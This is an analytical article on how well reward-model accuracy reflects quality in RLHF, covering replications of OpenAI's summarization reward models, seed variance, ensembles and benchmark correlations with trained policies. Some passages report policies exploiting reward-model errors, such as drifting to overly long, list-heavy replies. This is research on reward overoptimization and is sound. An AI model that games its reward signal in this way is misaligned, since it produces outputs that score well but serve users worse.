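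The two replications differ more in the spread between seeds. At the most similar sizes, the standard deviation is 1.3 points for Gleave and Irving's models and 0.3 for the Pythia models. If the 1.3 should be read as 0.6, the difference at these sizes could easily be chance. But Gleave and Irving's smaller models varied even more. Pooling the three sizes in each paper gives 1.9 points for their models, or 0.8 under the lower reading, against 0.27 for the Pythia models. Even the smaller ratio, about three to one, would arise less than 1% of the time if both recipes were equally variable.

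The test set's limited size explains little of the larger spread among Gleave and Irving's seeds. If two equally good runs choose different summaries in 15% of pairs, their measured accuracies on 50,719 independent comparisons would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points. Most of the spread among the seeds therefore reflects real differences in accuracy on this kind of data. The Pythia models' standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points are not far above that minimum.

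Several differences between the two projects could have caused this:

- **Starting model.** One team used Gopher models trained on general web text, and the other used Pythia models that had already learned to summarize Reddit posts.
- **Model size.** Two of the three Gopher models are smaller than any of the Pythia models.
- **Checkpoint.** One team chose the best checkpoint of each run on validation data, and the other trained every model for exactly one pass.
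- **Test split.** The match described above is an inference from the numbers, and a different selection of comparisons could change both the level and the spread.

Neither paper tests any of these explanations. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the pretraining as well and still found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on summaries with T5 models, so a spread of 1.9 points would be unusually large.

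The replications also differ on calibration. Gleave and Irving found that their models' probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, and that the match improved with model size and more training data. Huang and colleagues found that their models were more accurate when the score gap was larger, but were still imperfectly calibrated, probably because the validation comparisons are so varied. Reward models with similar accuracies on the same data can therefore differ in how trustworthy their probabilities are.

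### Does accuracy rise by 1.8 points per doubling?

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. They reported that each doubling of model size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8%, which presumably means percentage points. A relative increase of 1.8% would be about 1.2 points at an accuracy of 66%.

The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' reward models on all Reddit comparisons rose from 62.8% at 1B parameters to 68.9% at 6.9B. This is a gain of 6.1 points over $\log_2 6.9 \approx 2.8$ doublings in model size, or 2.2 points per doubling. At OpenAI's rate per doubling, the gain would have been 5.0 points.

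| Reward models | Sizes compared | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, scaling experiment | 160M to 13B | about 1.8 points |
| Stiennon and colleagues, average of the four same-policy tests | 1.3B and 6.7B | 1.5 points |
| Gleave and Irving, Reddit test set | 117M and 1.35B | 1.2 points |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries | 220M and 3B | 1.5 points |
| Huang and colleagues, all Reddit comparisons | 1B and 6.9B | 2.2 points |
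| Huang and colleagues, first part only | 1B and 6.9B | 1.8 points |
| Huang and colleagues, second part only | 1B and 6.9B | 2.4 points |

The second replication matches the claimed gain exactly on the first part of the validation data and exceeds it on the second part. The trained models are the same in both cases, so the choice of comparisons alone changes the estimated gain by a third. OpenAI's paper does not specify which comparisons its scaling experiment used.

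Seed variation gives the gain on all Reddit comparisons a standard error of only about 0.1 points, which is too small to explain why the gain is above 1.8 points. But most of the excess comes from the step between 1B and 2.8B, where accuracy rose by 4.1 points instead of the predicted 2.7. Between 2.8B and 6.9B, accuracy rose by 2.0 points, slightly less than the predicted 2.3.

The 1B Pythia models may have been weak. Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 2.8B and 6.9B models' choices matched GPT-3.5's on 73% and 77% of pairs, but the 1B models' matched on only about 40%, which is worse than chance. The learning rate is one possible cause. OpenAI tuned the rate for each model size, and its rate for the 1.3B model was five times the rate used for the 1B Pythia models. At the largest size, OpenAI's rate was only 1.7 times as high. If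 the rate was too low for the 1B models, the gain from size would look larger than it is, but Huang and colleagues did not test other rates.

Gleave and Irving's data are less precise. The 95% interval for their gain per doubling of model size runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 points, with OpenAI's figure at the upper end. The rise from 117M to 417M parameters could be due to chance, but the rise over the whole range is 4.3 standard errors from zero.

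Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gained 1.9 points per doubling from 220M to 770M and 1.1 points per doubling from 770M to 3B. They also trained a reward model from the public version of T5-XXL, which has about 11 billion parameters, and it scored 79.5%. That is 8.1 points above their 3B models, more than twice the gain expected from OpenAI's figure. They had pretrained the smaller models themselves, so the difference reflects both size and a different pretraining run, and it comes from only one T5-XXL reward model.

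Accuracies in that project are higher than in the other two. A T5 model with 770 million parameters reached 69.3%, compared with 66.9% for the 2.8B Pythia model. T5 may be a better starting point for this task, or the validation comparisons may have been easier. Eisenstein and colleagues treat their validation data as similar to the training data, whereas Huang and colleagues stress how much the released validation data differ from the training data. Accuracy gains within each project are therefore more informative than accuracy differences between projects.

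### A larger training set than the paper describes

The replications trained on more data than OpenAI's paper mentions. Stiennon and colleagues say the dataset has 64,832 comparisons, as do the notes with the release, but the released training split contains 92,858, or 43% more. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about the same size for the training split, listing 93,000 training pairs and 86,000 validation pairs, some of them about news articles.

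The discrepancy is not just a matter of adding validation data. OpenAI's appendix lists the number of training labels for each pairing of policies, and these add up to about 64,700. Huang and colleagues list the pairings in the released training split, and nearly all the large ones have grown:

| Where the two summaries came from | Labels in OpenAI's paper | Comparisons in the release |
|---|---|---|
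| A human and an early 1.3B model | 12,779 | 18,065 |
| The same early 1.3B model, twice | 11,346 | 16,273 |
| A human and a 750M model | 5,404 | 7,947 |
| The final 6.7B supervised model, twice | none | 5,614 |

The release might count repeated labels of the same pair separately, since OpenAI gave some pairs to several people. But the appendix also describes its count as a number of labels, so this explanation is uncertain. None of the replications explains the difference.

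The extra data probably had a small effect. Stiennon and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the data, so an increase of 43%, about half a doubling, would have given the replications about 0.6 points over models trained on 64,832 comparisons. The benefit could be larger on some subsets, such as pairs in which both summaries came from the final 6.7B supervised model. The replications trained on 5,614 of these pairs, while OpenAI's final reward models trained on none, according to OpenAI's list. OpenAI's 1.3B model reached 67.5% on this kind of pair.

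### Recent uses of the data

Researchers still use both the comparisons and the models trained on them, though often for purposes that don't test the original accuracies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the summarization data as prepared by Huang and colleagues, but labels the better summary in each pair with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, so accuracy on those labels measures agreement with Skywork rather than with people.

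*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from a 2.8B Pythia reward model already trained on the Reddit summaries and uses it to train a language model. GPT-4 then compares the language model's summaries with reference summaries. This shows that such a reward model is still useful for research, but the win rate against the reference summaries depends on the reinforcement learning and GPT-4's preferences as well as the reward model's accuracy.

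Huang and colleagues also used the same comparisons for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. The language model's probabilities then imply a score for each response. These scores were less accurate on the validation data than the reward models' scores, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The training method therefore affects accuracy even when the comparisons, their order and the starting models are the same.

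### What the replications could not test

All three teams found that average accuracy on Reddit summaries increased with every step up in model size, and models with one to seven billion parameters generally scored between 62% and 71%. These results support OpenAI's finding that larger reward models are more accurate, as well as the approximate accuracies it reported. They are weaker evidence for a gain of exactly 1.8 points per doubling, and they cannot confirm any individual accuracy in OpenAI's tables because no team reported results on the same subsets as OpenAI. The variation between OpenAI's seeds also remains unknown.

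Part of the missing comparison may now be possible. The release records which policy wrote each summary, and Huang and colleagues count 1,828 validation pairs in which both summaries came from the final 6.7B supervised model. At an accuracy of 67.5%, that many independent comparisons would have a standard error of 1.1 points, which matches the published value. The match makes these pairs a good candidate for the ones OpenAI used, but doesn't prove it. The same check fails for the 1.3B supervised model, because the validation data has 2,927 of its pairs, which would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of the published 2.0.

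A team could also score OpenAI's original 1.3B reward model on the 50,719 test comparisons without training another model. Stiennon and colleagues released the model with code for running it, but neither Gleave and Irving nor Huang and colleagues include it in their accuracy tables. Its score would show how much of the gap between 64.84% and 67.5% comes from the choice of comparisons.

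## Whether equal accuracy means equally good reward models

Two reward models with the same accuracy make the same number of mistakes on a test set, but they may make them on different comparisons. At 70% accuracy, each model is wrong on 30% of the comparisons. If the two are never wrong on the same one, they choose different responses in 60% of the comparisons.

Which mistakes a reward model makes can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose a language model writes 16 responses to one prompt, which form 120 pairs. One reward model ranks the responses correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Another only reverses the order of the six worst. Each gets 15 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 87.5%, but in best-of-16 sampling the first returns the worst response and the second returns the best.

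### What the training data leave open

A test set also gives little information about responses unlike those it contains. Two reward models might judge clarity identically, except that one adds a point for a bulleted list and the other subtracts a point. If, in every training and test comparison, either both responses contain a list or neither does, the two models have the same training loss and accuracy. They disagree once a policy writes lists in only some of its responses. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that several reward models fit the data equally well and random choices in training determine which one a team gets.

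Some of this freedom is harmless because a reward model's choice between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the gap between their scores. Two reward models can therefore give one response very different scores and still make identical choices. Any study of disagreement between reward models has to separate such offsets from differences in ranking.

### Ten scoring layers on one Gemma model

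Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured both kinds of disagreement on RewardBench among ten reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google. For each comparison, they calculated how much the preferred response's score, and the gap between the two responses' scores, varied across the ten models, measured as variance. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

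| RewardBench section | Variance of the score, mean | Variance of the gap, mean | Variance of the gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the two scores in a pair varied independently and by the same amount, the variance of the gap between them would be twice the variance of a single score, or about 8 to 11. The actual variance of the gap is between 1% and 28% of that. Most of the variation in the scores is therefore an offset that raises or lowers both scores in a pair together.

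The rest can arise even when models agree about which response is better. If one model gives a gap of 4 and another a gap of 8, they make the same choice, but the variance of the gap is large. This may partly explain the high value for chat, where many pairs compare a strong language model with a weak one and the gaps are probably wide. The number of reversed choices also depends on the average gap. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is typical for chat, fewer than one model in 100 would reverse the choice when the average gap is 3 points, but about one in three would when it is half a point.

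The main text describes the ten models as independently trained, but the appendix shows that they share every weight outside the final scoring layer. The team first trained one complete reward model for 4,125 steps. They then added nine more scoring layers beside the original one, froze the rest of the network, and trained the ten layers for another 2,060 steps. Each layer has 2,048 weights, so this second stage adjusted only 20,480 of the network's roughly two billion parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes the same procedure and step counts, so the two papers probably report on the same ensemble and are not independent evidence.

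Because the ten scoring layers share a frozen network, the loss is a convex function of each layer's weights, so it has no separate minima where different runs could end up. If the layers were trained for long enough on the same data, they would produce practically the same gaps. The remaining differences, which the variances measure, come largely from the layers' starting weights.

A rough calculation supports this. The optimizer usually moves a weight by at most the learning rate in each step. That rate started at 0.00001 and fell along a cosine curve, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in 2,060 steps. Huang and colleagues' rule gives the starting weights of such a layer a standard deviation of 0.022. If Banerjee and colleagues used a similar rule, the second stage could not have erased the random start.

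The experiment therefore shows that scores can vary widely when almost nothing differs between models. It doesn't measure how much scores would vary across ten complete training runs. They could vary more, because the networks would differ too, or less, because longer training would remove some of the initial randomness.

### Pretraining seeds and the choice of the best response

Eisenstein and colleagues trained whole networks, and their experiment is better evidence about separate runs. At each size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs, and these were almost equally accurate. They also added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero, which removes most of the arbitrary offset.

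The team then had these reward models choose the best of several summaries written by one policy. The table shows how often two reward models agreed on the best summary. "Same" means the two models came from one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

| Starting model | Best of 2, same | Best of 2, different | Best of 16, same | Best of 16, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 90.4% | 81.1% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
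| T5-large | 88.6% | 78.0% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| T5-XL | 85.9% | 78.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

When comparing two summaries, reward models from the same pretraining run disagree 10% to 14% of the time, slightly less than the 15% assumed in the earlier calculations for two runs of one recipe. Reward models from pretraining runs with different seeds disagree 19% to 22% of the time. With 16 summaries, reward models from different pretraining runs choose different winners more than half the time. Results are similar for chatbot replies, where reward models choose the same reply out of 16 in 55% to 62% of cases within a pretraining run and in 41% to 44% across runs.

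The T5-XL models were the most accurate of the three sizes, but those from one pretraining run agreed with each other least often.

Choosing different winners is not always a problem, since the best few responses may be almost equally good, but some of the disagreement does matter. When a T5-XL reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above the average summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and those from other pretraining runs scored it 1.68 above. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore depended on which reward model made the choice. Picking the highest score favors responses whose scores are too high by mistake, and models from the same pretraining run share some of those mistakes.

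### Whether disagreement reveals errors

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them into an ensemble should help. Eisenstein and colleagues chose the best of 64 summaries by averaging the scores of five T5-XL reward models. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with an ensemble from five pretraining runs. T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble, so it could share some of the ensemble's errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, also preferred the summaries chosen by the ensemble from five pretraining runs.

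The advantage is larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy can drift toward responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly. A penalty with strength λ limits this drift. These are the average T5-XXL scores of chatbot policies trained with T5-base reward models:

| Penalty λ | Single reward model | Five with one pretraining run | Five with different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
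| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The three methods are almost equally good under a strong penalty. Under the weakest penalty, the policy trained with a single reward model collapses, while the varied ensemble still gives a fairly good result. How good a reward model is therefore depends on how far training moves the policy away from familiar responses, which accuracy on a fixed test set cannot measure.

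Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of T5-large models from different pretraining runs, about half of the policy's replies contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that a high score is correct.

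Gleave and Irving tested directly whether disagreement among the members of an ensemble shows where a reward model is wrong. Human labels are too noisy for this test, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on some of them. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model but had different scoring layers and different random halves of the training comparisons. For each test comparison, they measured how much the members' predictions varied and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth.

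The rank correlation between disagreement among the members and error rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate experiment with human labels, choosing training comparisons on which the members disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, but they did not test this. Eisenstein and colleagues' results make the explanation more plausible, since new pretraining seeds increased disagreement and improved ensembles. It may not be the whole explanation, because even a perfect measure of uncertainty gives only the likely size of an error, and the actual error in a single case depends on chance. If every comparison were equally uncertain, the correlation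 between uncertainty and error would be zero.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate this uncertainty with less compute. Two are ensembles, one of 20 small scoring networks on a single frozen language model and the other of eight sets of LoRA matrices. A third method applies dropout repeatedly when scoring, and a fourth uses a Bayesian approximation to calculate the uncertainty of a single scoring layer. Each method gives every response a score and an interval. A choice counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap.

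The main measure in *RewardUQ* rewards confident correct choices and penalizes confident mistakes. With $T$ correct and $F$ wrong choices, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, it is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

Suppose a model makes 80 correct choices, 50 of them confidently, and 20 wrong ones, five of them confidently. It scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. A second model with the same accuracy but 15 confident mistakes scores 0.18.

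No method was best in every setting on RewardBench. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that kept the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The measured uncertainty also depends on design choices, such as an optional penalty in the ensembles' training loss that keeps weights near their random starting values to preserve disagreement. *RewardUQ* does not test any of the methods on a policy in training, so it cannot show whether a better score on this measure leads to better policies.

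### What accuracy predicts about a trained policy

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the result. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored the same responses. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest, as the preferred response, with a lower-ranked one, as the rejected response. They trained one copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization, then collected 12,190 blind votes from Chatbot Arena users.

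The table shows the resulting scores, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points. The accuracies come from a different part of the benchmark, where exactly one answer in each pair is correct.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct and incorrect answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
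| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Llama scored 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Three reward models with a rounded accuracy of 61% produced policies whose scores spanned 17 points. InternLM2-20B was more accurate than InternLM2-7B, but its policy scored 31 points lower. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.6, or about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

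Of all the measures Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on the human votes best predicted the trained policies' scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The two Athene models had the highest accuracies on these votes, 66.6% and 64.6%, and led to the two best policies. But with only nine reward models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95 for this correlation. The true value may also be lower than 0.77, because this measure was the best of many the team compared. And although Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate on the votes than ArmoRM, 62.4% to 60.6%, its policy scored 13 points lower.

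A reward model's accuracy in its worst category may matter more than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for categories such as mathematics, coding and easy prompts. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' scores peaked at 0.80 when they used a value near each reward model's lowest category score. Their explanation is that a policy in training can exploit any category where the reward model is weak.

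Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the quality of the policies. However, Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on that benchmark, and a measure that separates good models from bad ones can fail to rank the best few correctly. The correlation therefore does not mean that a higher score makes a reward model worse.

Malik and colleagues found that how well benchmark scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling. They were helpful but less predictive for reinforcement learning, where results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The reward model with the highest score was therefore not always the best choice for training a given policy.

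*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy in experiments with synthetic preferences. Reward models with similar accuracies produced quite different policies.

### Why the size of the score gaps matters

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. This is one reason accuracy may predict the first better than the second. If a policy maximizes its average score minus λ times its drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

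$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

A reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap of 0.8 makes those odds five times as high, but a gap of 0.08 raises them by only 17%. Two reward models whose rewards differ only by this factor of ten have the same accuracy.

Small gaps also slow training down. The direction in which the policy's weights should change is

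$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. If all responses score nearly the same, $r-\bar r$ is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a slow teacher for this reason, and that a less accurate one with more varied scores can raise true quality faster. Because the spread depends on the policy's own responses, the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

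Developers can fix a uniformly small spread by multiplying all scores by a constant or weakening the penalty. Neither helps if the scores vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Some algorithms instead divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies meaningless differences. If a judge gives every response in a group 8 out of 10, rescaling can't separate them.

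A wide spread may come from noise, so it does not in itself make a reward model better. In their 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues therefore strengthened the penalty on responses where their ten scoring layers disagreed. They trained GPT-2, a small older language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times with the ordinary one, and used a larger reward model to judge the results. With the ordinary method, 29% of policies ended up worse than the original, compared with 5% with the new one, while the average score was nearly the same. But the variance multiplies the penalty, so if it was above 3 on GPT-2's responses, as it typically was on RewardBench, the new method also kept the policy much closer to its starting point. A uniformly stronger penalty might have reduced the risk as well.

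### Using accuracy as a filter

The evidence supports using accuracy to rule out poor reward models, as long as the test resembles the intended use. It gives much weaker support for using accuracy to choose between two models whose accuracies differ by a point or two. The most important comparisons are between responses from the policy that developers want to train, and a public benchmark may include no such comparisons.

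A team with two equally accurate reward models can compare them in a small experiment before training anything. It can sample 16 responses from the policy for each of several hundred prompts, pick the response each reward model scores highest, and ask people to compare the two picks where they differ. If the picks differ on half the prompts, as they often do for reward models from different pretraining runs, 400 prompts yield about 200 comparisons. That gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if people prefer one model's picks 60% of the time. For reinforcement learning, the team should also check how much each model's scores vary across the 16 responses, and repeat the comparison during training because the policy's responses will change.
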